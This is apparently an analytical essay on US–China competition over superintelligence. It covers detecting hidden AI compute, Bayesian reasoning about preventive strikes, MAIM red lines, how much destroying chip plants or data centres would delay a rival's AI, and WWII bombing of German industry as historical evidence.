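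Scher and colleagues recommend a hotline as one of the first steps. But by late November neither government had announced limits on training, a count of chips or inspections of chip plants, and Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". On his return from Shenzhen he said that the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the model used by Abraham and colleagues, "Whoever wins SI wins" amounts to a belief that the gap between A and B is large, which makes mutual caution unstable unless both governments think the shared danger is even larger.

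## Whether a state could see what its rival is building

Without inspections, each government has to judge the other's AI from outside. People often call a superintelligence project "undetectable", but they may mean different things. A state might build a secret data centre, do secret work in a known one, or find an algorithm so efficient that ordinary hardware is enough for superintelligence.

### A hidden data centre

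Nearly all the electricity an AI chip uses becomes heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is hard to disguise. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can recognise one by its big flat-roofed halls, rows of backup generators, substations and clusters of large round fans. Satellite images taken over time also show how fast the site is growing, which does not always match what its owners have announced.

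*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that this method stops working below about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). A 10-megawatt building would cover only about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers would stand out because very few buildings that small have them. A 1-megawatt site could use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site would fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it comes from one open-source test, which found every site above that size and missed the four below it, and intelligence agencies may do better.

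Electricity use is another clue, but a state can hide some of its generation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much. Putting the whole site underground would be harder because it would still have to release its heat.

Analysts can also track the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, partly because it looked only for the largest sites, but has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly the most that a hidden cluster could contain.

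Smuggling makes the count for China especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Adding Epoch's figures for legal purchases and domestic production implies a Chinese total of about 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

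Data centres also need transformers, generators and cooling equipment, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find undeclared sites. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that American buyers will wait longer for Chinese-made components as China quietly diverts them to its own projects. But delivery times also lengthen when everyone is building data centres at once, so delays alone would be weak evidence.

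Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively hides it, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A cluster of 100,000 could train a powerful model, but it would be about 0.5% of the chips Epoch counted. Its owner would need some other advantage to overtake a rival that used its chips openly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power even under a treaty with strict American monitoring. A reader quotes this estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*, and the group stresses how uncertain it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's view that a secret project with about 1.5% of that computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That timeline assumes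 a treaty that also slows the spread of better algorithms, so a secret project would probably take less time without such a treaty.

A state might instead spread the work over many small sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds the method technically feasible, with the largest efforts growing about twentyfold a year, but concludes that developers who use it are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leaders this decade. That study covers training over the internet, whereas a government could link its own sites with much faster cables. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up.

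### Secret work in a visible data centre

A rival can hide what a data centre is for much more easily than it can hide the building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a site has or what type they are. Epoch works out a site's power from its cooling capacity, but its estimates of that capacity can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

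A state that knew exactly how many chips its rival had would still not know what they were being used for, since the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. An intelligence recursion would start on existing chips, so it would need no new building or power line and might hardly change the electricity use of a site that was already busy.

American analysts can learn more from public releases, because many leading Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and test. But they learn nothing about a model until its release, and a company that had built something decisive would have strong reason to keep it private. As an American example, Lohn (2026) testified to the congressional commission on China that Anthropic had not let outsiders try its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

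Espionage is therefore the best way to learn what happens inside a known site. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state intelligence services with 1,000 or more people, whose hackers can attack a project while other officers recruit its staff, over several years if necessary. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States, because American laboratories have lax security, while Chinese ones work closely with a government that watches its own citizens.

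A spy who gets close enough to measure a model may also be able to copy it. Arnold worries that this would raise tensions, since the victim cannot tell whether the spy came to watch or to steal. If the spy did copy the model, the spy's government would have less reason to strike.

### Better algorithms on ordinary hardware

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Arnold uses the episode to show that counting chips is not enough. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on about 2,000 chips, a cluster much smaller than those Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find.

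However, the surprise was partly due to inattention. DeepSeek had publicly released a preview of R1 two months earlier and a detailed paper on the underlying model in December.

Better algorithms make it easier to train an AI in secret because they reduce the computing power needed. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 H100 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. Astral Codex Ten expects that a dangerous AI will eventually need only the sort of hardware a university owns, and that no government could then be sure its rival was not training one.

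A state could also watch its rival's researchers and what they publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. Analysts could look for similar gaps today, but AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can infer less from silence than Flyorov could.

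An algorithm also gives a less secure advantage than a stock of chips, because ideas leak and a rival that learned the method could run it on more hardware. The danger is greatest if the discovery leads to superintelligence before anyone can copy it. Bombing a chip plant would be useless in that case, because the developer would need few chips and would already be using them.

### What a warning sign is worth

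Suppose the American government thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a secret superintelligence project. It then learns that Chinese companies are stockpiling chips, which it considers 80% likely if the project exists and 20% likely if it doesn't. Out of 100 such cases, 10 would involve a project, and companies would stockpile chips in 8 of those. They would also stockpile chips in 18 of the 90 cases without a project. That makes 26 cases of stockpiling, 8 of which involve a project, so the probability of a project is now about 31%.

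If the project is truly undetectable, the stockpile is just as likely whether or not the project exists. Seeing the stockpile, however alarming it looks, therefore leaves the probability that the project exists at 10%.

The government also has to compare the losses it would suffer from striking with the losses a strike could prevent. It suffers the former whether or not the project exists, but prevents the latter only if the project exists and the strike works. If there is a 31% chance that the project exists and a 40% chance that a strike would stop it, the strike succeeds about 12% of the time. To justify striking, the losses prevented by a successful strike must therefore be at least about eight times the losses from striking.

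| What the government learns | Probability of a real project | Loss averted must exceed the cost of striking by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent signs, each as above | 64% | 4 |
| One sign | 31% | 8 |
| A sign that is equally common either way | 10% | 25 |
| It looks for the sign and does not find it | 3% | 93 |

The bottom row shows the effect of an undetectable project. Finding no signs reassures a government only if the signs are informative. Otherwise, its estimate stays at 10% however much it searches.

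The top row is optimistic because it treats the signs as independent, which they rarely are. A plan to build a national cloud-computing service would explain both a stockpile of chips and a new substation. Arnold imagines the US government misreading such signs and sabotaging a rival over a harmless cloud project.

The starting figure of 10% is also a guess. Friedman writes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgments in international politics tend to be the most subjective. A government that started at 30% would reach 63% after seeing the same single sign. Two honest analysts could therefore give opposite advice based on the same intelligence.

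### Attacks without proof

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that secret arming can cause a war even when both governments reason well. In their model, a state decides whether to invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power in its favour. If its rival can see the decision, peace prevails because the state does not invest, knowing the rival would attack before the weapons were ready.

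If the rival cannot see whether a state has decided to arm, neither side can safely follow a fixed policy. If the state never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack, and the state could then arm without fear, but if it always armed, it would invite an attack every time. In a simplified version of the model, the state therefore arms just often enough to leave its rival undecided between attacking and waiting, and the rival sometimes attacks without conclusive evidence.

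If an attack has the 40% chance of working given above, and the feared loss is 20 times the cost of attacking, the rival is undecided when the probability of a real programme is 12.5%. At that probability, seven out of eight attacks would hit a state that was not arming. If attacks worked 80% of the time, the rival would be undecided at about 6%, and 15 out of 16 attacks would hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that, in general, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

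As in the earlier model of a declining state, a strike is worthwhile only if the feared shift in power is large relative to the cost of war. If the loss from that shift were only twice the cost of attacking, a strike with a 40% chance of success would not be worthwhile even if the state were certain the project existed.

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence had suspected. American officials reasonably concluded that a lack of evidence meant little in Iraq. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding the programme.

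One of the main signs cited for a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets. Iraq would have wanted rocket tubes with or without a nuclear programme, so the purchase was weak evidence of one. In early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that renewed inspections had found no evidence of a revived programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

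Saddam Hussein could have cooperated fully with weapons inspectors, and done so earlier, but he apparently wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons of mass destruction. A state that is behind in AI could make the same mistake by hinting at a breakthrough to look strong.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a government will sometimes attack a weapons programme that does not exist, but not that it would do so when the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Bush administration expected a quick and easy victory. In the months before the invasion, North Korea expelled international inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This was much better evidence of a weapons programme than the United States had on Iraq, yet it did not attack North Korea.

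AI also fits the model imperfectly. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, distinguishes power shifts caused by economic growth from the more common ones caused by military investment. A state can decide against a weapons programme to reassure a rival, but no government could easily give up the computing power behind AI, much of which comes from companies that want to sell services. Seeing everything a rival is building would therefore do less to prevent war over AI than it does in the model.

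*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that another kind of uncertainty, about how far the balance of power will shift, makes war less likely. In its model, states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Standard models treat the shift as known, and as a result predict too many wars. A government that judged AI by its past effects on military power might well expect a modest shift and wait. It would also be slow to recognise a sudden leap.

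### Red lines and time to react

Poor visibility is a particular problem for MAIM, which relies on rivals noticing each other's progress in time to sabotage it. Arnold thinks governments would raise false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary attacks and then retaliation, and would also miss real breakthroughs, which could let the rival win. If each side fears that the other is about to attack over a supposed breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

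In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a red line works only if the rival has to cross it to reach superintelligence and the other side can see it happen. Fully automated AI research, the red line that Hendrycks favours, is hard to detect. AI already helps with research, and its share of the work can grow gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack. A foreign government would have to judge a rival's progress from a distance, when even the developers cannot predict how good their next model will be. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools.

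A state would have very little time to react to what it saw. Abecassis says automated research is about the last point at which anyone could act, because the next step might be a decisive advantage. He also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect each other's projects, but the threat is convincing only if they can already see when to carry it out.

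Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Arnold's complaint is really about the race to superintelligence, since without MAIM rivals would see just as little of each other's work and be more likely to panic. That is a fair defence of the proposal, but they concede that poor visibility could plausibly drive states to attack early or by mistake.

If a recursion took the estimated months to years, a state would have time for a cyberattack on a data centre, but probably not for a strike on a chip plant.

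They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have hinted that a bad enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit is. But everyone would know if the American power grid went down, so the uncertainty is about how Washington would respond. With AI, a government may not know whether anything has happened, and vague threats deal less well with that problem.

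They answer the second problem by suggesting that inspections could support other red lines, drawn earlier and with more room for error. This would work if the rival agreed to inspections, which raises Abecassis's circular problem again. A state might avoid it by bargaining for inspections instead of trying to get them through threats.

### From the hidden project to the visible plant

Like Gwern, Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a leading-edge chip plant in secret, and they expect this to remain infeasible for some years. Abecassis therefore suggests moving the red line back to advanced chipmaking or to the concentration of computing power in data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

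A red line would have to forbid something new. Both countries already use AI chips in large numbers, and China already makes its own, so it is too late to deter either. The United States could threaten to act if, say, China began volume production with its own EUV machines. Analysts would have a fair chance of detecting that, but it would show only that China could make better chips, not whether it had a superintelligence project.

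Secrecy makes chip plants a more attractive target if a government is confident that a project exists but cannot find it. Suppose a trusted defector raises the probability that the project exists to 90%. The government cannot attack the data centre without knowing where it is, and an attack on the chip plants has, say, a 10% chance of stopping the project. For the strike to be worthwhile, the harm averted by stopping the project would have to be about 11 times the harm from the strike. That is a demanding condition, but a frightened government might believe it was met.

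With no evidence, the probability stays at 10% and the factor rises to 100. The government would also have no new reason to attack this year rather than last year, since its fear would be no greater. A state willing to bomb chip plants on those grounds would have to be willing to bomb them at any time. Complete secrecy therefore mostly removes the trigger for an attack. But a government that was very afraid from the start and waiting for an opportunity might still act on a change unrelated to AI, such as a war that had already begun.

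The danger therefore comes from partial knowledge, which describes what the United States knows about China better than what China knows about the United States. The United States is unsure how many chips China has, let alone where they all are. China can follow most of the American build-up through company announcements and satellite images. It cannot see how capable the unreleased American models are, and it would learn more about that by stealing a model than by bombing TSMC.

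## Whether losing its chip plants would stop a rival's AI

After a strike on its chip plants, a rival could still run the chips it already had, so the strike could set back its AI only by limiting how many new chips it got.

### New chips and installed compute

How much a country is set back by losing its supply of new chips depends on how fast its computing power was growing. Suppose its installed compute was growing 2.5-fold each year until a strike ended that supply. After one year the country has 1/2.5, or 40%, of the compute it would otherwise have had. After two years it has 16%, and after three about 6%. It still has all the compute it had on the day of the strike, except for chips that have since failed.

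Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the installed total tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate. Spending plans suggest that compute will between double and triple each year. If it doubles, the victim of a strike has 50% of the compute it would otherwise have had after one year and 25% after two. If it triples, the victim has 33% and then 11%. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

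A strike on the plants would have almost no effect for the first three to six months, because chips already on their way would still be installed. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch thinks 12 to 16 million were running. Installing the rest would have raised the world's running compute by 25% to 67% without any new wafers.

A state that feared a strike could stockpile chips, but it couldn't train AI on those chips while they were in storage. When installed compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the chips added in the past year make up 60% of the total, so holding a year's supply in reserve would leave 60% of the country's chips idle.

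Installed chips also wear out, though slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training around 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 8% of the chips a year. That rate would lower the 40% above to 37%, and the 16% to about 14%. The 8% rate is probably too high, since engineers can clear many faults, but spare parts would be scarce after a strike.

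Owners mostly retire AI chips because better ones come out. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to provide less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their introduction. If no better chips arrived, the old ones would be worth running for as long as they worked.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Better algorithms would partly make up for the missing chips. Researchers combine the two in "effective compute", which is actual computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues used, a country with no new chips would still have nine times as much effective compute two years after the strike as on the day of the strike. With new chips, its effective compute would have grown 7.5-fold a year, to about 56 times the starting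 level, so the strike would leave it with 16% of what it would otherwise have had.

The same numbers show how long the delay would be. Let g be the yearly growth of compute, a the yearly gain from better algorithms, and T the number of years that a project would still have needed without a strike. To finish, the project must multiply its effective compute by (g × a)^T. Without new chips it gains only a factor of a each year, so it finishes late by

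T × ln g / ln a

With g = 2.5 and a = 3, the delay is about 0.83 × T. A project that needed another year would finish about ten months late if the plants stayed shut throughout, and less late if they reopened.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Effective compute after two years without new chips | The same with new chips | Delay to a project one year from completion | Delay to a project three years from completion |
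|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 25× | 16 months | 4 years |
| 3× | 9× | 56× | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 100× | 625× | 5 months | 14 months |
| 50× | 2,500× | 15,625× | 3 months | 8 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He adds that he might answer differently on another day. The data are poor because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for training, and models that do well on benchmarks may do less well at real work.

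*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× a year by a different method. It tracks the cost of running models at a given level of performance, excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20× for the coming year, despite the 60× in its title, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. It measures how quickly developers can match an ability others have already reached, which may be easier than reaching a new one.

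All these rates come from years in which compute was growing, and they might fall if that growth stopped. Some improvements help mainly at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Ho discusses, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with thirty times the compute. A country stuck with its old chips would gain less from such improvements. If the yearly gain fell from 10× to 5× after a strike, a project one year from completion would finish a year late instead of five months late.

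Ho thinks the evidence for this is shaky, because it extrapolates from tiny experiments to models a hundred thousand times larger. He also points out that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably thanks to better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why OpenAI's GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5. But this is only partial evidence that progress would continue without new chips. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025, so its researchers could run far more experiments even if the final training runs stayed small.

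Whether losing the plants would stop a rival matters most if AI takes over AI research. In the usual model, progress speeds up without any new hardware if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If the true figure is above it, a country could go through an intelligence explosion on the chips it already has, and an attacker would gain very little by destroying its plants. If the figure is below it, progress would slow down unless more chips arrived, so the plants would matter a great deal.

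### Chip plants and data centres compared

An attack on data centres, unlike one on chip plants, has its largest effect at the start. If a state destroys 90% of its rival's installed compute but leaves the plants alone, the rival immediately drops to 10% of the compute it would have had without the attack. If the plants keep delivering chips and the rival has somewhere to put them, it recovers to 64% after one year and 86% after two. The rival has less compute than if it had lost its plants instead for about the first eight months, and more after that.

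The next table gives the resulting delays if compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year. It assumes that destroyed plants stay shut until the project is complete.

| Time the project still needed | Delay if it loses the chip plants | Delay if it loses 90% of its data centres | Delay if it loses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 4 months | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 10 months | 2 months | 2.9 years |
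| 3 years | 2.5 years | under 2 weeks | 4.6 years |

Losing both delays the project by much more than the sum of the two separate delays, because the rival cannot replace the chips it has lost and has to make up a tenfold loss through better algorithms alone. Even so, the losses only delay the project. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the delays in the last column shrink to between 1.1 and 2.2 years.

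These figures are based on the simplifying assumption that progress depends only on the effective compute available at the time, and they leave out chips in transit. They also overstate the effect of attacking data centres. Developers can copy a trained model to other sites, and destroying the building where they trained it then achieves little.

Destroying 90% of a large country's AI chips would also be a huge undertaking. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, holds somewhat over a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If the world's running compute has grown 2.5-fold since the end of 2025, Colossus 2 has about 3% of the world total and 4% of the American total. At the current rate of growth, new chips would replace that computing power in about two weeks, although the buildings and power connections would take much longer to replace. Data centres may become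 somewhat better targets, since Epoch finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the total has grown.

A strike on chip plants causes the longest delay when it comes years before the rival would finish, which is also when the attacker has the least evidence that it needs to strike. A strike three years before completion delays the project by two and a half years, and one three months before completion delays it by about ten weeks. A frightened government could still reason that it should strike early. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that its rival will have superintelligence in three years, and expects to be 90% sure once the project has only three months to go. The expected delay is 0.2 × 30 = 6 months from the early strike and 0.9 × 10 = 9 weeks from the late one. But four out of five early strikes would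 start a conflict over a project that was never going to succeed.

### If the United States lost Taiwan's plants

The United States has the most to lose from an interruption because its computing power is growing quickly and nearly all of its new chips come from Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Without Taiwan's plants, American compute would follow the worked example fairly closely, though Arizona, Samsung and Intel might replace some of the supply. If a tenth of the expected new chips still arrived, the country would have 46% of its expected compute after one year instead of 40%, and 24% after two years instead of 16%.

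A country that lost its chip plants could still give a single AI project much more compute by moving existing chips to it from other users. In 2025 the five largest AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI used only 10% to 15%, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Cloud customers, smaller companies and the systems that choose advertisements used much of the rest. On Epoch's figures, half of all American AI compute at the end of 2025 was nearly six million H100-equivalents. If the government had given that much to OpenAI, the company's supply would have more than tripled.

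At its recent pace of growth, OpenAI would have gained about that much in the following 11 months anyway. A strike on Taiwan's plants that frightened Washington into such a step could therefore give the leading American project more compute than it would have had in peacetime for most of the first year. The chips are of several makes and sit in many buildings, so no project could use all of them for a single training run, but they would still be useful for experiments and for running AI researchers. Washington could do this only once, though, and after that year the shortage would begin to slow the project.

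China would not catch up quickly either. If American compute stopped growing at seven times China's, and China's kept growing 2.5 times a year, China would need a little over two years to catch up. It would probably take longer, because the Nvidia chips that China buys or smuggles also come from TSMC. The wider economic damage would also hit China harder than the United States. A study described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces chips through the two economies and finds China 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock.

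### If China lost its own plants

Chinese developers get computing power from Chinese chip plants, legal imports, smuggling and data centres abroad. An American attack on SMIC's plants would cut off only the first.

How much computing power China would lose with its chip plants depends on American export policy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that the H200 sales then in prospect could give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could make that year. If Chinese plants supply a fifth of new chips and total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, losing those plants leaves China with 88% of its expected computing power after one year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would exceed anything China could produce at home before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations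 per second as an H100, so that purchase would add more computing power than China's estimated total at the end of 2025.

The United States would stop those sales before it bombed anything, and the strike would make sense only if it also closed the other two routes. Smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips that China would need to close most of the gap with the big American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But smuggling could matter to a country with no other supply, since smuggled chips may already make up a third of Chinese compute.

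The effect of renting chips abroad is harder to judge. Epoch AI notes that American rules have generally let Chinese customers use chips in other countries, subject to checks on who they are and what they do. Washington has begun to tighten these rules, and could order most American-owned data centres to cut off Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to enforce even its existing controls, the US government needs something like a rule requiring companies to identify their customers.

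China's own plants also make too few AI chips for their loss to matter much yet. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, and that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. Data centres that rely on Huawei's chips are therefore growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects that it will reach 141,000 by early 2028, growing about 1.5 times a year.

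One site may not be typical. But if all of China's compute grew at that rate after an American embargo, losing its plants would leave it with 67% of its expected compute after one year and 44% after two. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a project one year from completion would finish about four months late, less than half the delay in the American case.

The best time for an American strike is hard to identify. A strike now would cut China's chip supply only slightly, but by the time Chinese production had grown, China would have more chips installed.

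### What a delay is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that sabotage and attacks can slow AI but are unlikely to halt it for good. Algorithms and hardware keep improving even without a large cluster in one place. Once enough improvements have built up and developers can spread training over many smaller sites, they will no longer need the big data centres that an attacker could destroy.

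Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss attacks on AI projects and data centres. Their point about better chips is weaker when the targets are chip plants, because engineers could still design better chips after a strike, but nobody could make them in quantity without a working plant. Their point about better algorithms still holds, because researchers can improve algorithms on the chips they already have. As long as algorithms keep improving, losing the plants would delay any given level of AI but not prevent it.

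The best reply is that a delay may be worth having, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves accept. Extra time could let researchers find better ways to keep AI under control and let governments and societies prepare for it. It might also be enough to negotiate an agreement. Someone who thinks superintelligence built today would probably kill everyone has a strong reason to want two more years, even if nothing can prevent superintelligence forever.

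The case for a strike is weaker for a state that fears only its rival. In the earlier model of a declining state, which values each year at 90% of the one before, a delay of two and a half years is worth 23% as much as permanent prevention. A ten-month delay is worth about 8%, and a ten-week delay about 2%. A state that could overtake its rival during the delay would gain more, but on the figures above China would struggle to do so within two and a half years.

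The attack would also affect how the victim used the time, probably leading it to put its remaining chips under military control, hide its work and spend less effort on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states in such a standoff would train AI systems to prevail over an enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. They are unsure whether this risk would outweigh the benefits of the extra time. They think deterrence deserves the most serious consideration if there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, is imminent, but a strike on chip plants would buy the least time in that situation.

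Progress might also speed up again once the plants reopened. After two years of threefold annual gains, each new chip would do the work of nine chips from the time of the strike, so the victim could make up much of the lost progress faster than it would have made it without the strike.

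## Whether bombing keeps a factory shut

The delays estimated in the last section depend on destroyed chip plants staying shut until the rival finishes its project. Bombed factories have often reopened much sooner than that. How much the attacker gained depended on whether the bombed country needed the product at once, whether it had stocks or substitutes, how fast workers could repair the damage, and whether the bombers came back.

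The fullest evidence comes from the Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War. The American government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944, and its staff of about 1,150 inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, collected records and questioned the surviving leaders. In its summary (1945), the Survey warned against assuming that what worked in Europe would work under other conditions, and chip plants did not yet exist.

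### Ball bearings, 1943

Aircraft, tanks and factory equipment all need bearings, which let machine parts turn with little friction. About half of Germany's supply came from in and around Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town with five bearing factories, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*. American planners reasoned that German war production could not continue without bearings, and the survey reached the same conclusion.

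On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 did not return. The town's output in September was 35% of its pre-raid level. On 14 October, 228 bombers did severe damage again, but German fighters and anti-aircraft guns brought down 62 of them and damaged another 138. At that rate of loss, a bomber force would shrink to about a fifth of its size after five raids. The Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without fighter escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

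During those months, the German government gave one official unlimited priority in requisitioning men and materials, and he spread production over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, manufacturers drew on large stocks, and Germany bought more bearings from Sweden and Switzerland. The bombs had damaged the machines much less than the buildings, which the survey found to be common in such raids. Output was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944 despite further attacks, and the survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the survey's directors, still called the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants "sadly useless" decades later, in an essay that Outlook India published.

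While the shortage lasted, some factories sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to fetch bearings by the case. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, claimed in his memoirs that arms production would have stopped within about four months if the Allies had attacked all the bearing plants together and kept returning. Speer is a self-interested witness, and the Allies did not have enough bombers in 1943 to test his claim. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*, 85.9% of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany fell after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Schweinfurt therefore shows how an industry recovers from occasional raids, but it is weak evidence of how the industry would have withstood a sustained campaign.

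A heavier attack on the aircraft industry did no better. In the last week of February 1944 and the weeks after it, American bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. The German air force still accepted more new aircraft in March than in January, and it accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The industry had a lot of spare capacity, its machine tools survived well, and managers could divide the work among many small workshops.

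Some later historians think the survey underrated the bombing of 1943. Adam Tooze argues that British raids on the Ruhr disrupted supplies of steel and parts so badly that German arms production stopped growing for months. If he is right, a broad attack on a region's industry held back arms production that year when precise attacks on a single product had not.

### Synthetic oil, 1944

German aircraft flew almost entirely on fuel from 13 synthetic oil plants, which made it from coal, and three smaller ones that opened in 1944. The Allies began attacking the plants in May 1944, when they had long-range fighters to protect their bombers and the German air force could no longer resist effectively. The plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, a drop of about 95%. Their output of aviation gasoline fell by an even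 larger share, from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

Germany repaired these plants at least as energetically as the bearing factories. It put as many as 350,000 people to work rebuilding them, dispersing them and moving production underground. The record of Leuna, the largest plant, shows why this was not enough.

| Attacks on Leuna | Time until the plant restarted | Highest output before the next shutdown |
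|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | About 10 days | Unknown |
| 28 May | 6 days | 75% of capacity, in early July |
| 7 July | 2 days | 53%, on 19 July |
| 20 July | 3 days | 35%, on 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five more up to 7 October | 11 weeks after the July attacks | 28%, on 20 November |

Leuna's workers restarted the plant within days whenever the bombing paused. But they never had time to finish the repairs, and each recovery reached a lower output than the one before. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant averaged 9% of capacity. Keeping output that low took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, 50% more than the Allies dropped on Schweinfurt.

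Germany's fuel plants were vast and complicated, and it had not managed to disperse them by the time it surrendered. Its fuel stocks lasted about six months. The air force shortened pilot training to save fuel, and early in 1945 the Red Army overran 1,200 German tanks that had no gasoline.

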